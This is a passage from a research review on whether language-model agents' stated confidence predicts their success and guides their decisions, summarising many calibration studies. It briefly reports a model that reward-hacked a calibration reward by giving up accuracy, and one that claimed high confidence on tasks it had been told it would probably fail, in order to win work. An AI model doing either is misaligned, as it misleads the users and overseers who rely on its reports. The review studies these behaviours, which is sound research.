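All of these estimates were less accurate than a constant. Stating GPT's success rate of 35% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, while GPT's best score was 0.31. The corresponding constant scores 0.17 for Gemini, whose best score was 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude, whose best score was 0.26. Choosing the constant requires knowing the success rate in advance, but a developer could estimate it from a few dozen past tasks.

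Estimates made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did for all three models, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are too small to establish that estimating before the work is better. GPT's AUROC, for example, had a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Three independent comparisons would all favor the same method by chance one time in four, and these three weren't independent because they used the same tasks. The results more strongly suggest that seeing a finished patch helped very little.

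Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch draws an agent's attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Following estimates like these would not protect a developer from failing patches. If a developer accepted every patch that an ordinary review rated at 0.70 or above, its decisions would be fully consistent with the stated confidence, but it would still accept 72% of the failing patches.

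Having the reviewer look for bugs reduced that share to 45% and raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. But lowering every estimate makes an overconfident reviewer better calibrated even if its estimates are no better at separating good patches from bad ones. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failures. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failures suggest that their reviewers found real faults, though the gap between successes and failures wasn't statistically significant for either model. In one case, a one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

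For GPT, a correction fitted to the ordinary review's estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But those estimates were nearly uninformative, so the correction mostly replaced them with the average success rate. The company could use the corrected estimates to predict how many patches would fail, but not which ones.

Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models overrate their own work. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them an average of 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

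### Estimates while the agent is working

Estimates during a run could let a developer stop a failing agent early. Kaddour and colleagues had the separate agent read the record of each run at 25%, 50% and 75% completion. Between the first and last checks, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

They conclude that this doubt was uninformative, because confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed. Stopping every run with a low estimate would therefore have cancelled many of Claude's successes. Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the later two, but Gemini had only 22 successes, so the rise may be noise.

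In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

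The contrast may come from who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. An outside reader may also mistake unfinished work for failing work. The studies also used different models and tasks, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

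For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the task and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and later, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. An estimate taken partway through could therefore be more useful than one taken near the end. Several of these models regained some of the lost discrimination when asked to reflect on their submitted answers. Reasoning models did no better than the others at predicting success or updating their estimates.

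### Choosing which jobs to accept

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues did make decisions depend on the estimates. They offered each model nine Python programming jobs, one after another. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining earned nothing. In a single reply, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the job and learned the result, and the whole history stayed in its context. They ran 512 such sequences, and on average the model could solve half of the jobs.

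The penalty equals the reward, so the decision threshold is 0.50. A model that states 0.80 confidence for every job should accept them all, expecting to earn $0.60 on each. Half of its attempts fail, so it will earn nothing on average. Its policy consistency is nevertheless 100%, and its regret is zero under its own beliefs.

This is roughly what happened to GPT-4.1. Its stated confidence and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began declining more jobs and was accepting about half of them by the fifth. Its profit rose even though its estimates did not get better at ranking the jobs. Expected profit per job is

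0.5 × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted).

A model that accepts every job earns zero, while one that accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.20 per job. Even a mediocre ranking is therefore profitable if the model uses it to choose which jobs to accept.

Barkan and colleagues asked whether the models' choices were rational given their inflated estimates. For each amount of profit a model could have accumulated, they found the confidence threshold that best separated the jobs it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of the threshold. They conclude that the models decided approximately rationally and that poor estimates caused the poor results.

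The models in this experiment overestimated their chances of success, but their choices mostly fitted those estimates, so the fault lay in the estimates themselves.

The fit is weaker evidence that confidence guided the decisions of models that accepted almost every job. If a model accepts 95% of jobs, a threshold of zero correctly classifies 95% of its decisions even if confidence played no part in them. The evidence is stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined about half of the later jobs. The penalty was also small, whereas the mismatches in RiskEval appeared mainly when the penalty for a mistake was at least ten times the reward.

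A second rationality check adds nothing. Barkan and colleagues inferred how much each model valued money, using the fact that accepting and declining should be equally attractive at the threshold. If p is the threshold at accumulated profit w, and u is the value the model places on money, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

This rearranges to

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p)/p.

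The finding that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent would, doesn't depend on what the models did. The right-hand side of the calculation is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the result would always be the same.

The thresholds were generally above 0.50. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but the models were more likely following the prompt's instructions to decline any job they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Risk aversion would be strange with such small sums, since a threshold of 0.80 implies that each extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much as the one before.

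If the goal is to maximise expected profit, this caution was itself a small action-belief gap, because declining a job at a stated confidence of 0.60 gives up an expected $0.20. The caution still helped, because the stated confidences were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's past failures affected its choices much more than its stated confidence, so making the model follow its stated confidence exactly would probably have reduced its profit.

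### Small models on terminal tasks

A newer study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), looked at estimates of success made before any action, using models released in 2026. It tested agents that do jobs such as configuring a server or repairing a code project by typing commands into a terminal. *Blind Spots* compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two models of 9 billion parameters on 100 tasks from OpenThoughts-TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average estimates below are the paper's overconfidence figures added to the actual success rates.

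| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: estimated | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The three models' overconfidence ranged from 13 to 38 points on TBLite and from 15 to 41 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark. All three lowered their estimates on Terminal-Bench by nearly as much as their success rates fell. If a developer had measured each model's overconfidence on TBLite and subtracted it from that model's Terminal-Bench estimates, only 2 or 3 points of overconfidence would have remained.

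That correction would fix the average without showing which tasks would fail. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had always stated its actual success rate, they would have scored no worse than 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. GLM-5.2 came close to this, but the small models did much worse.

A model's estimate of its chance of success can reflect the task description more than the model's ability. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance that they would set up an authenticated network connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

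Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise success afterwards. Each model scored 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task and selected the one with the highest score. Random selection would be right 42.0% of the time, and perfect selection 85.0%, because some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B's selections were right 54.2% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55.4% and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. Because the scores alone determined the selection, a wrong choice on a task that had a successful attempt was a failure to recognise success.

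### How search and code tools change confidence

Using a tool can change a model's confidence by more than the result justifies. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a search tool on factual questions with a tool for running code on maths problems. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt offering the tool, and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

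| Tool and benchmark | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Searching raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code can fail with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The difference could also come from the tasks, because the model had only a search tool for trivia and only a code tool for maths, and its confidence on the maths problems started near 97%, which left little room to rise. Even with the code tool, the model's stated confidence in its wrong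 answers averaged at least 87%.

They then used reinforcement learning to improve the stated confidence. An obvious reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero then scores zero. A model that tries its best and honestly reports its probability p of being right scores only p² on average, or 0.04 when p is 0.2, so it gains little by attempting hard questions.

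Their alternative gives a correct answer a reward of at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0:

- correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong: −β₂q²

where q is the stated confidence, and β₁ and β₂ set how much it matters. If the two weights are equal to β, honest reporting is the best strategy and earns p + βp² on average. The model then has a much stronger reason to find the right answer. With unequal weights, the reward favours a confidence above or below p.

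The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions show why the difference matters:

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Separate rewards for right and wrong | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The squared-error reward produced excellent calibration and discrimination, but accuracy fell by half, so choosing an agent by ECE or AUROC alone would have selected the worst one. Xuan and colleagues attribute this result to reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

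With the separate rewards, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and calibration improved for all three models (3 to 7 billion parameters). On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.29–0.61 to 0.11–0.19, but it was still 0.24–0.33 on the two benchmarks used for training. In a separate test with the code tool, ECE on the AIME maths competitions fell only from about 0.69 to 0.52–0.57.

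This training aimed to make the agents' confidence more predictive. Xuan and colleagues did not test whether the agents then searched more or abstained more often when their confidence was low.

### Stating a belief with each move

Long tasks can also make a model less able to state a usable belief. In Joshi's chess variant with hidden royal pieces, each reply had to contain a legal move and a valid set of probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite managed this on 85.6% of its first 25 turns and 47.8% of the next 25. In ordinary chess, with the same reply format but no hidden piece, the rate fell only to 65.7%. The drops mentioned earlier, between isolated positions and real games, were also in the share of usable replies, not in the accuracy of beliefs.

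Flash-Lite had the worst record of the models tested, with one success in 62 confident captures. The others ranged from 2 out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these samples are tiny. Once players could move the royal status, no method Joshi tried could reliably predict the royal piece better than a uniform guess. Flash-Lite therefore erred by stating high probabilities about a piece it had little means of identifying.

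It is harder to tell whether the model's moves followed its beliefs. In the 91 captures Joshi examined for this question, Flash-Lite took a piece it had listed as possibly royal 24 times, or 26.4%. Chance would produce about 29.2%, so there is no sign that the stated beliefs guided these captures. But capturing an ordinary piece is often a good move in chess, and ignoring a guess about the royal piece may be sensible. In one game, the model gave two squares 70% and 20% odds of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, which did not clearly contradict its stated belief. The captured piece happened to be the royal one, so the model won.

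### Predicting success from the record of a run

If agents' own estimates are unreliable, another approach is to predict success from the traces they leave. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens as it worked:

1. Record the log-probability of every token the agent generates during a run.
2. Reduce these to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes between steps or varies within them, some describe the beginning and end of the run, and others describe its length and structure.
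3. Collect runs that are already labelled as successes or failures, and learn a weight for each number.
4. For a new run, add up the weighted numbers and a constant to get a score s, and convert it to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 becomes 0.50, for example, and a score of −1.1 becomes 0.25. The researchers penalise large weights because a formula fitted to a few hundred labelled runs could otherwise fit only those runs. One version of the penalty also sets many weights to zero, and the table compares the formula fitted with that version to the agents' verbal confidence.

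| Benchmark | Verbal ECE | Predictor's ECE | Verbal AUROC | Predictor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the predictor almost eliminated calibration error but ranked runs only slightly better than verbal confidence did. Much of its advantage came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. A transfer test supports this explanation. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained the predictor on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and applied it to HLE, its ranking score (AUROC) was unchanged at 0.645, but its calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.504.

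Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was left out of the training, the resulting predictor had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA itself. The GAIA-trained predictor still ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.647. Zhang, Xiong and Wu call the general version a possible universal reliability layer, but a developer would still need labelled runs from the intended task to check its calibration. The method also needs access to token probabilities. Its main tests use complete runs, so the evidence is stronger for checking finished work than for stopping an agent early.

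The predictor's score also can't serve as the agent's belief when measuring an action-belief gap. If an agent states 0.90 confidence in its answer and submits it while the predictor gives 0.30, the agent has acted in line with its stated confidence. The low score is a reason to check the answer, but it doesn't show that the agent had doubts and ignored them.

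## How does the surrounding context change what a model commits to?

One explanation for the action-belief gap is that a model reads more text when it acts than when it answers a bare question in a static test, and the extra text changes its decision.

If the surrounding text contains evidence, the model's belief should move and its decision should follow, so a changed decision is not necessarily a mistake. Under probability theory, the new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times more often such evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and a certain price pattern appears 1.1 times as often before rises as before falls. The pattern should move the probability of a rise from 0.50 to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. If the pattern is equally common before both, the probability should stay at 0.50, however professional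 the chart looks.

### A market panel and the decision to answer

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested 12 models on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, such as whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. The August preprint, by a single independent researcher, used 40 cases from after the models' training cutoffs, and half of the cases ended in a rise. A model could answer with a probability, search the web for information available so far, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable, and any answer counted as a commitment.

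| What accompanied the question | Decisions to answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The indicators were figures that traders calculate from past prices and volumes, such as moving averages and the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent gains with recent losses. The models could read a panel of these indicators, because when a question in a companion test could be settled from the panel, such as whether the RSI was above 42.6, they nearly always answered, and answered correctly.

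The word "commitment" makes these answers sound bolder than they were, since a model that gave a 52% chance of a rise counted as having committed. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% reduces the full-panel rate from 54.0% to 7.5%. Aggarwal also set no reward for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so answering "52%" was no worse than declining. The panel clearly changed the kind of reply models gave, but few of the replies expressed much confidence.

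### Real numbers and invented ones

Aggarwal ran a second experiment on a different set of 24 market events to test whether the data had to be true. The false values came from another date for the same asset, and the panels contained no inconsistency a model could detect.

| Panel | Decisions to answer |
|---|---|
| Small and real: price, seven-day change, RSI and volume ratio | 24.5% |
| Full and real | 37.6% |
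| Full, with six false technical indicators | 38.3% |
| Full, with everything false except the asset's name | 36.8% |

The rate with the wholly fabricated panel was therefore about 12 points above the 24.5% baseline. Aggarwal calls this baseline "no panel", but it included four real items, which is probably the main reason its rate was so much higher than the 6.5% for a bare question. The 12 points measure the effect of replacing a small, true panel with a large, false one. On a separate set of cryptocurrency questions, adding a panel in the same small format raised the rate from 9.4% to 34.7%, so the 24.5% probably already includes much of the effect of seeing a panel.

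GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B produced nearly all of the 24.5%, answering 88% to 100% of the time regardless of the panel. Most of the increase came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time with the small panel, 62.5% with the full real one, and 70.8% when six indicators were false. Four models never answered, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave replies that Aggarwal's program could not read. These differences don't seem to be stable traits of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the time with the full real panel here but never with the largest panels on cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% here to 86.1% on those questions.

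The similar rates for real and invented panels don't establish Aggarwal's conclusion that the models respond to the form of the evidence and not its content. Since the models could not tell the two apart, even an ideal reasoner would have treated them alike. One model cited a downtrend in the invented indicators to justify its forecast, so it was evidently using their content.

A better reason to call the answers unjustified is that real indicators didn't help either. On the 40 share questions, forecasts made with the full real panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from saying 50% every time. The weather questions were different because their panels, which raised the answer rate from 9.1% to 55.7%, included a computed probability of rain. Such forecasts have some skill even ten days ahead, so answering near that probability was sensible, as Aggarwal acknowledges.

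### Did the models' beliefs move as well?

The decision to answer changed much more than the stated probabilities. Between the bare question and the full panel, the answer rate rose by 48 points, while the average distance of stated probabilities from 50% rose from 4.7 to 7.7 points. But the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. If the averages use only those probabilities, they compare about 31 answers given without a panel with about 257 given with one, and don't show how a model's belief changed on a question it first declined and later answered.

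Another measure, the models' ratings of their own predictive edge, did change in Aggarwal's test of seven models on 16 cryptocurrency events. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, the answer rate rose from 0% to 50.0%, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 14.1. Some replies left the rating blank, but this is still evidence that the indicators changed what the models reported believing as well as what they did.

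Standard calibration metrics gave mixed results for the 257 full-panel answers. The average stated probability of a rise was 49.1%, close to the actual rate of 50.6%. ECE was 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten. With five bins, the wide middle bin combines forecasts just below and just above 50%, and their errors can cancel out. AUROC was 0.346, so the models tended to give higher probabilities to shares that then fell than to shares that rose.

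This does not support Aggarwal's broader claim that calibration screening cannot detect the problem, since the Brier score, AUROC and ten-bin ECE all showed that the forecasts were poor. The AUROC result is also less certain than its published 95% interval of 0.280 to 0.413 suggests. That interval is about as wide as 257 independent answers would produce, but the answers covered only 40 cases, and the models agreed with each other 90% of the time. An interval that accounted for this could be wide enough to include 0.5, the score for random ranking.

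As in the earlier escalation example, none of these metrics assesses the decision itself, here whether to answer. An added instruction affected that decision as strongly as the data did. When Aggarwal told models to judge first whether the outcome could be known, the full-panel answer rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

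### One sentence of confidence or doubt

A change in tone can alter a decision even when the data stay the same. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, a September preprint, isolated this effect by adding one sentence to a model's reasoning:

1. They gave the model a problem and access to a tool, and recorded whether it answered directly or called the tool.
2. They took the same reasoning, up to the point where it ended, and added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer."
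3. They let the model continue and recorded its choice again. They never ran the tool.

In one case, a model was asked whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. It had already worked out that he died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959. After the sentence of doubt, it called the search tool to check those dates.

The measure of movement, called sensitivity, is the share of problems on which the model calls the tool after doubt minus the share after confidence. The tests covered nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, on up to 1,000 problems from each of two datasets. MuSiQue problems come with the passages needed for an answer and a tool that picks out the most relevant one. StrategyQA problems are yes-or-no questions, and the tool is a web search. Sensitivity was positive in all 18 experiments, with a median of 20.6 percentage points. It was 53 to 70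 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

Saxena and Upadhyay's other measure, targeting, is whether the model changed the right decisions. They call a change well targeted if the model switches to the tool on a problem it failed without tools, or switches to answering directly on a problem it solved without tools. They then compare the share of well-targeted changes with the share expected if the changed decisions were picked at random.

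Suppose a model would answer 100 problems directly and can solve 70 of them. A sentence expressing doubt makes it call the tool on 20, including 10 it can't solve. Half of the changes are therefore well targeted, compared with the 30% expected from a random choice, so the lift is 20 percentage points. If the model always followed the sentence and called the tool on all 100, the share would be 30% and the lift zero.

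Across the 18 experiments, the median well-targeted share was 42% and the median lift was only 2 points, but individual results varied widely:

| Model and dataset | Tool calls, no added sentence | After confidence | After doubt | Changes well targeted | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 58.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, StrategyQA | 32.5% | 26.6% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 33.0% |
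| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 80.5% | 57.0% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.8% | 13.4% | 79.9% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, MuSiQue | 10.0% | 4.5% | 28.7% | 36.9% | 44.7% |

It isn't obvious that a model should ignore the added sentence. If the model had written "I do not feel confident" itself, that would be a good reason to check the answer. Here the experimenters added the same words to every problem, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. A model that combined them with its own assessment would still have changed its decision mostly on problems where its reasoning was weak. Most models showed little sign of doing this, even though in 17 of the 18 experiments, when no sentence was added, they called the tool more often on problems they could not solve.

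The targeting measure may be too harsh. Its competence label is based on a single attempt, so luck decides whether a model that solves a problem half the time is labelled able or unable to solve it. The measure also counts any tool call on a solvable problem as a mistake, but a call that uses few resources, as in the earlier search example, can be worthwhile even when the model would probably solve the problem alone.

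In a further condition, Saxena and Upadhyay offered the models a free expert that, according to the prompt, always returned a correct answer. Calling the expert was therefore never worse than answering directly. The models still answered 19% to 96% of problems themselves, and 11% to 45% of those were problems they had failed without tools.

The experiments don't show whether the added sentence worked by changing the model's belief, because Saxena and Upadhyay never asked the model for a probability after adding it. Wording can also have effects that don't depend on how much confidence it expresses. The supposedly neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at." reduced Qwen3-32B's tool calls on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the sentence expressing confidence did.

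### Longer conversations and stored memories

In a conversation, evidence and tone often arrive in the same message, as when a user objects to an answer and supplies another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested their effects separately in several open models. Asking again or agreeing with the model corrected almost no wrong answers, but stating the correct answer corrected many. A plausible wrong answer also drew the models away from correct ones, so they were not simply recognising the truth. Likewise, a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of errors that had survived a repeated question, while one without it corrected at most 12% under the main scoring method.

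Tran also found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy was flat or rising. In the same conversations, the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. An apparent drift in belief may therefore depend on which measure of confidence the experimenter chose.

A calibration measurement can also stop being accurate after one persuasive message. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasion raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on trivia questions from 0.22 to 0.42. Some of the increase came from lower accuracy, because the model abandoned more right answers than wrong ones.

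A model's confidence should rise when a conversation supplies useful information, but not just because the conversation gets longer. To test these effects separately, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models identify a city from successive clues and replaced some clues with filler. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence did not tend to rise as real clues accumulated, with a rank correlation of −0.07 between turn and confidence. The correlation was 0.69 when they instead asked the model whether the clues were sufficient to settle the answer and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. This measure was also better at distinguishing clues from filler.

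In a small test reported in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026), neutral requests to elaborate had little effect on models' stated confidence. Over five turns, average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by less than one point for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used only 15 questions per model, so these figures are weak evidence about longer conversations.

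Text from earlier sessions can also affect actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored personal preferences, such as impatience or a concern about cost, and then gave agents tasks where those preferences did not apply. The preferences worsened the tool settings that agents chose at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers refined the 105 scenarios over several rounds as a stress test, so the rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

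*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of drift in what models say and what they do. The paper uses "belief" to mean a position on a moral, political or safety question, not a probability of being right. The researchers recorded each model's position and its choice of tools in a related task, then measured both again after debates, persuasion or long reading.

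| Model and activity | Stated positions changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Stated positions mostly changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing over ten rounds of persuasion, so a model's stated position partway through could be a poor guide to what it would do later. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its positions on a selected set of topics. It changed the same percentage when researchers removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic, so the shifts did not depend only on relevant arguments.

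Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour broadly align with changes in stated belief, but similar overall rates are not enough to show this. In the debate test, the rates at which GPT-5's statements and actions changed add up to 95.3%, so the two could have changed on entirely different questions. Testing whether actions follow beliefs as a conversation gets longer would require comparing the two changes question by question.

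## Is the knowledge missing when the model acts, or present and unused?

Differences in context cannot explain the whole gap. In RiskEval, models wrote their confidence and their decision in the same reply, and the two still disagreed. Four other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated number measures something other than the estimate that guides action | Actions fit another internal estimate better than they fit the stated number | Actions depart from that estimate just as far |
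| Useful information does not reach the choice | Beliefs recovered from the model would support better actions than it takes | Acting on the recovered beliefs earns no more |
| Training builds a habit of answering | Models answer too often, especially after training that rewards only correct answers | Training that penalises wrong answers leaves the habit unchanged |
| Models cannot choose at random | Models fail when the best policy is to vary their actions at random, but succeed if given a random number | Failures continue with a random number, or appear just as often when one action is clearly best |

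Much of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal activity. If a probe can predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, the activity contains information about whether the answer will be correct. But the probe learns from labelled examples that the model never received, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

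### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained one probe, using a prompt that asked only for an answer, to predict how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. They trained a second, using a prompt that asked only for a confidence, to predict the number the model would state. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

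Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity, so the two probes can be compared by the angle between their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine similarity between these two probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

Comparing one direction for accuracy with one for stated confidence could miss information that the two signals share in other directions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and tested whether a probe could still predict stated confidence. The probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

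The models' internal activity therefore contained information about accuracy that their stated confidence mostly left out. This result describes the poor calibration more than it explains it, because we should expect probes for stated confidence and accuracy to point in different directions if the two are only loosely related.

Miao and Ungar then used activation steering to change the confidence the model stated. For each question, they compared the model's activity under prompts that produced high confidence and prompts that produced low confidence. They averaged these differences and added multiples of the average to the model's activity while it stated its confidence. On maths problems, steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45.3% to as low as 18.2% or as high as 85.8%.

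They also used steering to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the chance of a right answer, and they chose a steering strength that would make the stated confidence match that estimate. On the MATH benchmark, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The comparison did not include the probe's own predictions, which a developer could read without steering the model.

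The paper's claim that reasoning corrupts confidence is less convincing. When a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. But that prompt asked for the confidence first, and Miao and Ungar measured the model's activity before it had written anything. The reasoning had not happened yet, so it could not have caused the change, but the wording of the prompt may have.

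The study's main limitation for understanding the action-belief gap is that it measured no actions. Earlier results conflict on which internal signal actions follow. Yamin and colleagues found that diagnoses contained information about illness that stated probabilities lacked, which is what we would expect if actions drew on a more accurate estimate. In Kumaran's abstention tests, however, the part of stated confidence unrelated to correctness still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer. A direct test would measure both internal signals and a decision on the same questions, then check which signal predicts the decision.

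A model's stated confidence may also differ from its own estimate because it has an incentive to misreport. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a model its true odds of success and gave it a reason to win work from a user. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) tests whether information affects a model's choice in a setting where a program can compute the best move. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. Each prompt included the whole grid and whether the agent had the key. The researchers recorded 3,194 moves the model made after reasoning, and also forced it to choose a move before reasoning.

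They estimated beliefs with probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining the three gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. To estimate what the model valued, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to preferences. It gives each state a score g and assumes that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to higher-scoring states:

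P(move a) = exp(g_a) / Σ exp(g_b)

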